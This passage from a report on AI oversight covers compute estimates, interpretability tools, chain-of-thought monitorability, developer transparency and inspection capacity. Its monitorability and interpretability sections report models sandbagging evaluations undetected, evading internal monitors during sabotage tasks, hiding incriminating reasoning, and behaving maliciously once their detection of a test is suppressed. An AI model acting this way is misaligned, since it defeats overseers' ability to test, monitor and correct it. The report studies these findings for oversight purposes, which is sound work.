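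Some models are more certain to belong in the count than others. Epoch labels its estimates high-precision for 9 of the 33 models, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10. The speculative entries include OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The list includes its only three video models, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, because they seemed better than a Meta model trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP and because their developers had plenty of chips.

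### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

When a developer publishes a figure for training compute, Epoch uses it. Otherwise the analysts prefer to count the arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes. For a language model, this means multiplying the number of weights by the amount of training data and then by six. If they don't know those numbers, they can work from the hardware. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Epoch assumed that the chips achieved 30% of it:

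2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Neither method works for many closed models, because the developer doesn't disclose the model's size or the hardware. Sometimes the only evidence is a remark about cost. In March 2025, Anthropic corrected a writer who had covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (reproduced in Willison, 2025). From comments like this, Epoch estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which spans almost a factor of ten.

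In other cases, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the analysts fit an S-curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute they know. They then use the curve to estimate the compute of a model from its score when its compute is undisclosed. Their final figure is the median of the estimates from all available benchmarks.

To test this method, they hid the known compute of one model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a very large model from a small one, but errors of this size matter near a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

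The method becomes less reliable as models improve. S-curves flatten at the top, so a small difference between two high scores implies a large difference in compute. On a standard logistic curve, going from 98% to 99% takes a step about 18 times as large on the logarithmic compute scale as going from 50% to 51%. Training methods also become more efficient, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. For this reason, the analysts did not use scores to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro.

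Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because the extra computing these models do while answering raises their scores without more training. Epoch put o1 on its list because OpenAI had probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips to train one that large. This argument supports a guess about whether o1's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but not an estimate of the amount.

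When Epoch does record a number, it labels how confident it is. It puts a 90% probability on a "confident" estimate being within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore ranges from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷, which includes both thresholds in the forecasts.

### The missing figures for 2026

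For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 24 above 10²⁶, and Epoch's median is about 30 above 10²⁶. These forecasts still can't be checked against Epoch's list, because it contains no model released after the middle of 2025. It also omits Grok 4, which had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The database behind the list is still growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the analysts updated it on 24 November 2026, and it covers more than 3,700 models.

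The published list of models stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether Kumar and Manning's two forecasts for the end of 2026 were right. It contains 33 models, below the bottom of their range, which is 51. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, it contains Grok 3, Grok 4 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4, while their range begins at 12. The list ends too early to include GPT-6 Astra, so that model's absence doesn't suggest that it took little compute to train.

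Charts can easily hide missing compute figures. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* plots Epoch's compute figures and distinguishes those that developers reported from those that Epoch estimated. A model with no figure doesn't appear on the chart, so a year in which developers kept their compute secret looks the same as a year in which nobody trained a large model.

The growth of the largest training runs may also have slowed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in Transformer, describes headlines in late 2024 that declared scaling dead and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 the following February. Developers might have moved compute from large initial training runs to reasoning, experiments and serving customers. If so, there would be fewer models above 10²⁶ FLOP than forecast, however many chips the industry bought. Public data can't show whether growth has slowed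 or has continued without developers disclosing it.

Better figures on how developers divide their compute would help, but those are scarce too. Kumar and Manning started from an estimate that training took 40% of AI compute in 2024, while the figure was 90% in an Epoch AI model of the economy, perhaps because it included experiments. Epoch had only three data points when it compared the cost of final training runs with total spending on R&D compute. Two came from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

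The gap is partly old, but it has become more serious. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues found 81 models that had used more than 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might have, but whose developers had not published enough to confirm it. They urged developers to report their compute. Regulators may now have a better count than researchers do. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a guide to that part of the AI Act, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold. A published total of those notifications would test both forecasts better than any public list, although it would miss models that developers don't offer in Europe.

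## What makes AI systems hard to inspect, and is it getting worse?

Compute figures are missing because of secrecy, but the third step of the argument usually refers to technical opacity. In May 2026, United Nations University wrote of decisions that nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can "fully explain". The word "fully" matters because researchers can now explain parts of what large models do.

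### Why the weights don't reveal the reasons

Suppose an insurer trains a tiny network to flag unusual claims. The inputs are the amount claimed, c, and the customer's usual amount, u, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two artificial neurons each compute a number, and the network adds the two numbers together:

h₁ = max(0, c − u)

h₂ = max(0, u − c)

score = h₁ + h₂

The weight on c is +1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second, so an auditor can't tell from either weight alone whether a larger claim looks more suspicious. If the usual amount is 0.3, raising the claim from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6. If the usual amount is 0.8, raising the claim from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4.

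An auditor could still work out that the score is the distance between the two amounts, because there are only two neurons and both inputs have names. Each neuron is either on or off for a given claim, and each pattern of on and off gives the inputs a different effect on the score. A layer of 30 neurons has up to about a billion such patterns. In a large language model, most neurons also take their inputs from other neurons, and those inputs have no names.

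The obvious remedy is to find out what each neuron responds to and give it a label. This usually fails because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Networks represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is about dogs") than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons. Here is a way to fit three features into two neurons whose activity can be positive or negative:

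| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Contracts | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text about dogs sets the neurons to (1, 0). To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in that feature's row and adds the results. This gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for each of the others, and if the network discards negative values, only dogs remain. A text about both dogs and cars sets the neurons to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features then reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three topics occur together, the activities cancel out and the network recovers nothing. The scheme works only when few features are present at once, as in most texts.

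Researchers call this superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks that developed such arrangements without anyone designing them, in one case fitting five features into two dimensions. In the table, neuron 1 helps represent all three features, so no single label fits it.

### What interpretability can explain

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the model's activity x, a long list of numbers, as a sum of directions from a much longer list:

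x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N

Each direction d stands for one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training penalises both errors in the sum and large total strength, so most of the strengths end up at zero. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would recover the three rows of the table. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this for one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers raised its strength far above normal, the model wrote that it was the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. The list of features was incomplete, though. The model could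 name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

Circuit tracing follows how a model's features influence one another as it produces an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with components that are easier to read, then traced single prompts through the resulting model. When a prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, then promoted the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

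They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. The team chose the prompts and judged the results itself, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the model researchers understand.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes a newer method of looking for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W converts the list into a score for every token the model could produce next. The same conversion works badly in earlier layers, which store information in a different format.

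To correct for this, the researchers measured how a small change to the list at one layer alters the final list, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, which gave one matrix, J, for each layer. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, applies it to the activity h at that layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here, norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out patterns of activity that make a word more likely in general, since a pattern may lead to a word in one text for reasons specific to that text.

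In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had registered the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it otherwise had not. In a model they had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

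These findings are relevant to Rost's hypothesis that even full access to a model can't resolve its opacity once the model can detect an evaluation. For at least one model, access to the internals helped researchers notice that it was detecting evaluations and counteract this.

The lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns it reads the J-space, and Anthropic reports that most of what a model does, including grammar and recall of simple facts, doesn't involve this space. With the J-space blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. An inspector can learn something important by finding "trick" in the J-space, but can't conclude that the model is safe if nothing suspicious appears there.

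Others can test the method on models whose weights are public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one such model. Inspecting a closed model this way requires the developer's permission, so secrecy can prevent inspection even when the technical problem is partly solved.

### Is interpretability catching up?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. He thought extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027 and considered it unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they work. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

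Critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability research can keep up with the growth of AI systems. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue that a model with a vast number of interacting parts may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather study a model's overall representations than its individual mechanisms.

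Researchers inside the field have also raised doubts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity did better, especially on types of request not in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, wrote that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, though it could be one safeguard among several.

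The critics seem right that a complete explanation is far off, since even the successes of circuit tracing were partial. The J-lens supports Amodei more, because it revealed warning signs in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It is less clear whether it would reveal them in a model that misbehaves in a way nobody planned. Interpretability and capability also have no common unit, so nobody can calculate which is growing faster.

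An inspector doesn't always need an explanation. Chesterman points out in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that medicine accepts treatments that pass clinical trials even when it is unclear how they work. He thinks this is appropriate for some decisions but not for legal ones, which require reasons that apply to the individual case.

### Written reasoning as a partial window

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and anyone can read these steps without special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes them valuable for overseeing AI. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of consecutive computational steps before it produces a token. On a problem that needs more, it has to write down intermediate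 results and read them back, so the text contains some of the actual working.

This argument doesn't cover easy tasks. In the circuit-tracing research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model didn't need written steps to do the sum, so its written explanation didn't have to match the calculation.

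Korbak and colleagues also called the opportunity fragile. If developers reward only correct answers, the text may drift away from readable English. If they penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text while still acting on it. A new architecture might do long calculations without writing anything. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

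About a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

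Astra's system card, which The Stack quotes, reports "significantly lower" monitorability than Sol's across most output lengths, so Astra writing less can't fully explain the decline.

OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, and that it found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI also judges Astra to be better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors behind those flags rely partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in that text.

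Astra's design worries some researchers more than its test results do. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's reported use of a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written tokens. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until humans could see none of a model's reasoning, though they didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

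### Does opacity grow with size?

Growth in compute would directly support the third step of the argument if larger models were always more opaque. We can't clearly predict from superposition whether opacity increases with size, because a larger network has more room to keep features apart but also learns more of them.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning becomes less informative as models grow. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the written steps probably had little effect on the answer. By this test, the reasoning of larger and more capable models was less faithful on most of the tasks studied.

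Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found something similar in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. Both results fit Korbak's argument, since a larger model can do more of the same task without writing anything down. But Guan and colleagues also found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer, which larger models may have to do on harder tasks.

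Tests of individual units in vision networks suggest that size matters less. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that strongly activated one unit of a network and asked them to pick another image that would do the same. Across nine models, neither the size of the model nor the size of its training set affected how well people did. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old.

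So more compute doesn't necessarily make a network more opaque, but a small network isn't necessarily easy to understand. The second point matters more for step three, because most published models are small.

The decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra may have little to do with scale, because the two models differ in training and reportedly in architecture as well as in ability. Developers can also choose to preserve readable reasoning, though doing so involves trade-offs, so this kind of opacity is partly a design choice.

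The trend in technical opacity is mixed. Researchers can see more of what happens inside large models than they could in 2023, but written reasoning, the easiest thing to inspect, became a less reliable guide to one of the most capable models of 2026.

### What developers disclose

The best record of AI companies' secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team of university researchers has published three times. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which other products are built.) The index gives a company one point, up to a total of 100, for each specific piece of information it makes public about its main model, such as the compute used in the final training run. Because the score measures only disclosure, a company can score well with a dangerous model if it is open about it.

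| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information gathered by the index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports submitted by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, public information for 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was meant to provide a baseline for judging whether companies become more or less transparent, with indicators that would be adjusted as the field changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the original 100 indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. They may have been willing to provide some of that information in 2023 if asked.

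The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the scoring criteria changed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. Some became stricter. A company used to earn a point for describing capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became more lenient, giving credit to a company that lacks a piece of information but says who has it. Stanford HAI, which published a summary of the index, also warns readers about the change in criteria.

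The group of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025, with an average of only 21.5 points. For eight companies, Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare both years directly, and their average fell from 53 to 47. That is a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 for the index as a whole. (The paper prints two different scores each for Meta and Anthropic. Only the higher ones, 31 and 46, fit the overall mean, so the comparison uses those.)

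The average also combines large gains and large losses. IBM rose from 64 to 95 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. The six companies that have appeared in all three editions still averaged about 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, almost entirely because AI21 Labs and Amazon started from very low scores.

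Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of growing secrecy than the index's total scores, because they don't depend on how points are added up. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and the size of its training data in 2024, but neither in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that provides its compute. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used, but no longer how many.

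Companies are most secretive about the early stages of building a model. On average, they earned 27% of the available points for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind their models, compared with about half of the points for disclosing how people may use the models and how the company monitors them. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute reveal the least about it. This helps explain why nobody outside the companies can check the forecasts about very large models in 2026.

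Companies have reasons for withholding this information. Google argues that compute figures, combined with details of a model's design, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Anthropic states that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators is proprietary. Copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from describing their training data. Yet IBM earned every point in this category, so secrecy on this scale is a choice, although openness may have greater drawbacks for companies competing to build the most capable model.

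Information about risks is patchy too. Four of the 13 companies tested for risks before releasing their main model and published the results at release. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50 points in 2025, compared with about 35 for the other eight. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the most influential of the five, averaged only about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

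Several of the largest developers have therefore become more secretive since 2024, especially about data and compute. The trend since 2023 is mixed. The index's third edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October, so the index can't yet show whether disclosure changed in 2026.

### What developers disclose about agents

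Less information is available about AI agents than about the models behind them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

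Eight of the 45 items concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). The missing share was highest for agents that businesses configure for their own work (66%) and lowest for chat-based agents (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, but its customers would then know no more than if it had run no tests.

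Almost all the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so findings about a few models apply widely. But only four agents came with a system card that covers the agent itself. Knowledge is also often divided between companies. For example, the software company HubSpot lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use these agents, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

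Some agents are hard even to notice. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of telling users by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six identify themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify their source. This lack of disclosure also makes agents hard for outsiders to count.

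The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about their safety. The second edition covers fewer systems in more depth and uses substantially different criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure improved. Safety information remained scarce, however, while developers released agents at an increasing rate.

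## Can inspection keep up with the number of systems?

Examining a system takes somebody's time even when its developer discloses everything. The fourth step of the argument assumes that the capacity for this work grows more slowly than the number of systems. Let S₀ be the number of systems today and R₀ the number that inspectors can review in a year. If systems grow by a factor g each year and reviews by a factor h, then after t years

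share of systems reviewed = (R₀ / S₀) × (h / g)ᵗ.

Take some invented figures: 100 systems, 50 reviews, g = 2 and h = 1.3.

| Year | Systems | Reviews | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 65 | 33% |
| 2 | 400 | 85 | 21% |
| 3 | 800 | 110 | 14% |

Inspectors more than double their output in three years, yet the share they cover falls from half to about 14%.

The share of systems inspected depends heavily on g. Hugging Face's public catalogue has recently grown by a factor of 1.46 a year, and at that rate the same inspectors would still cover 35% after three years. If the number of systems instead rose by a fixed 100 a year, the share would fall to 27% in the third year and then recover, reaching 63% by the tenth, because inspection capacity that grows 30% a year eventually outpaces any fixed yearly increase in systems. Inspectors fall further behind every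 year only if the number of systems keeps growing exponentially, and the counts of published models don't clearly show that it does.

### How far does one review reach?

The formula overstates the work because it treats every system as a separate job, even though identical copies need only one review of their weights. The work grows with the number of distinct models and uses. For example, a hospital and a bank may run the same model, but the hospital needs to know whether the model overlooks drug interactions, while the bank needs to know whether it treats applicants equally.

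Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 systems run on five models, and that reviewing a model takes 60 days and reviewing one use of it takes three. Repeating the model review for every system would bring the total to 6,300 days. Reviewing each model once and each use separately would take 600. Another hundred systems on the same five models would add 300 days.

This saving depends on the models not changing after inspectors review them, and a little training can change a model considerably. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, leaking personal information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each method used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. For every fault,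 the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

A report on the model's honesty written before that half-hour would have been out of date afterwards. This change was an improvement, but fixing one fault can worsen another, and Chen and colleagues had to reject some methods that damaged the model's general abilities. They didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but the researchers had to train and test those models to find out. An inspector who approves a model therefore can't assume that the approval still holds after a customer has trained it further.

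Settings can change a system's behaviour without any training. In summer 2026, investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of an incident involving the company's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filters for hacking-related content interfered with this work until the company let the investigators use the model without them. Someone who had tested only the filtered version would have learned little about the unfiltered one.

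A short repeat of the original tests might be enough for some derivatives, such as quantised copies. Systems that developers update constantly need more attention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, recommends "continuous, risk-responsive assurance".

### How many reviewers are there?

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, is about as big as the Commission planned in 2024. That May, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported a planned staff of more than 140. By August 2026 the office had about 145 employees, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, and the researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that about 35 of them supervised the most powerful models. Other counts are similar, with Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts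 Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) giving 36 for the evaluation unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes an official reply that over 40 people work in the safety unit.

Critics want far more. Dagens PS reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take over 150 people, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes a member of the European Parliament who wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. Those two units had 71 people between them in summer 2026. The Commission expects about 40 more positions to open during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion by 38 people, possibly the same posts.)

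If the Commission fills all 40 posts, the two units will grow by 56%. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above the AI Act's threshold grows by 52% in 2027. European staff could therefore roughly keep pace with the number of these very large models for a year, though from a low base.

Filling the posts will be hard. Transformer found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Hiring takes several months, and applicants must be EU citizens.

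The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has fewer of these problems. It is a research organisation inside the British government, not a regulator, and it tests leading models before release with the developers' cooperation. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from about 90 in August 2025.

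In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period, but spread over three years the money would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60%. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that a further £40 million will pay for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving AI agents. The equivalent American agency gets only $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. Such large differences between governments suggest that inspection capacity depends partly on political choices, as well as on the supply of experts.

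UK AISI began testing in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). That is about 15 a year, roughly as many new models as Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier, but Hugging Face's users add about a million models a year. UK AISI also tests only for the most serious risks, so it doesn't check, for example, whether a model treats loan applicants fairly.

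Inspectors don't need to review every system. Participants in a meeting that UK AISI describes agreed that evaluators have to set priorities because their money, staff and time are limited. Downloads are one rough guide, and they are so concentrated that a hundred reviews would cover more than half the downloads of Hugging Face's 3,000 most popular models. But choosing by downloads would miss a rarely downloaded model used for something dangerous.

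Private and nonprofit evaluators add some capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that planned to release a standard for independent evaluations, listed speakers from METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and SecureBio for its launch, though that list may not cover every evaluator in the field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes it difficult to compare evaluators' results. One evaluator may therefore have to repeat another's work.

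### What can reviewers see?

An auditor with *black-box* access can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that a rigorous audit needs more. With *white-box* access, which includes the weights, an auditor can use interpretability methods or train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. The auditor can also mount stronger attacks by calculating, rather than guessing, which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely.

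*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and defends its advantages: auditors can easily repeat their queries, the same method works whatever is inside the system, and granting this access carries fewer risks for developers. It also claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That looks too strong now that some models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. UK AISI is researching this behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

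Anyone with an account can run black-box tests on a commercial model, but white-box work on a closed model requires the developer's cooperation and scarcer skills. The number of superficial reviews can therefore grow much faster than the number of thorough ones.

Even invited investigators may see only part of what they want. METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices but couldn't query the main model involved in the incident or search the company's infrastructure directly. OpenAI supplied more data when asked and had the right to redact non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced its decisions while drafting the report, though it stood by its conclusions.

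### Tests that models outgrow

Once every new model passes a test of dangerous abilities, inspectors can no longer use it to show that a model lacks an ability or to measure how far a model exceeds the test. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that performance in some areas doubled every eight months, and that models rapidly overtook the expert results the institute used for comparison. The Star reports that by spring 2026 the institute had found that models could quickly complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

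Harder tests cost more to make. METR's measure of task length depends on timing skilled people, and it is already unreliable above 16 hours. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks would take 150 hours if each task lasts an hour, and 3,000 hours if each lasts 20. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the cost would rise from $22,500 to $450,000. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, the cost of testing them at their limit doubles too.

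### More text than people can read

AI agents also produce far more material than an investigator can read. In METR's investigation, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators spent six days on the investigation and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, reading them all would take one person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

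The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. Paying people $150 an hour to read the transcripts would have cost nearly $10 million on the same assumptions. This inquiry was limited, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

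### Can AI do the inspecting?

If AI can read 1,300 transcripts in a few days, cheaper computing should make inspection cheaper too. In the formula, h would rise along with g.

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates a common kind of black-box test. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether a model will cover up a mistake. An AI model called the auditor invents a situation and acts it out with the model being tested, writing messages and simulating tools and their results. If a conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can back up and try something else. Another AI model, the judge, then scores the transcript for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic says researchers can test an idea this way in minutes.

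Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports. It has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to recognise them as tests. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 scenarios, and UK AISI's red team, which tests models by attacking them, helps develop it.

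Chen and colleagues automated a later stage, in which researchers try to correct the faults that tests have found. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in writing, and an AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model, and a separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

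gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark got zero overall. This discouraged them from doing well on one benchmark at the expense of the others.

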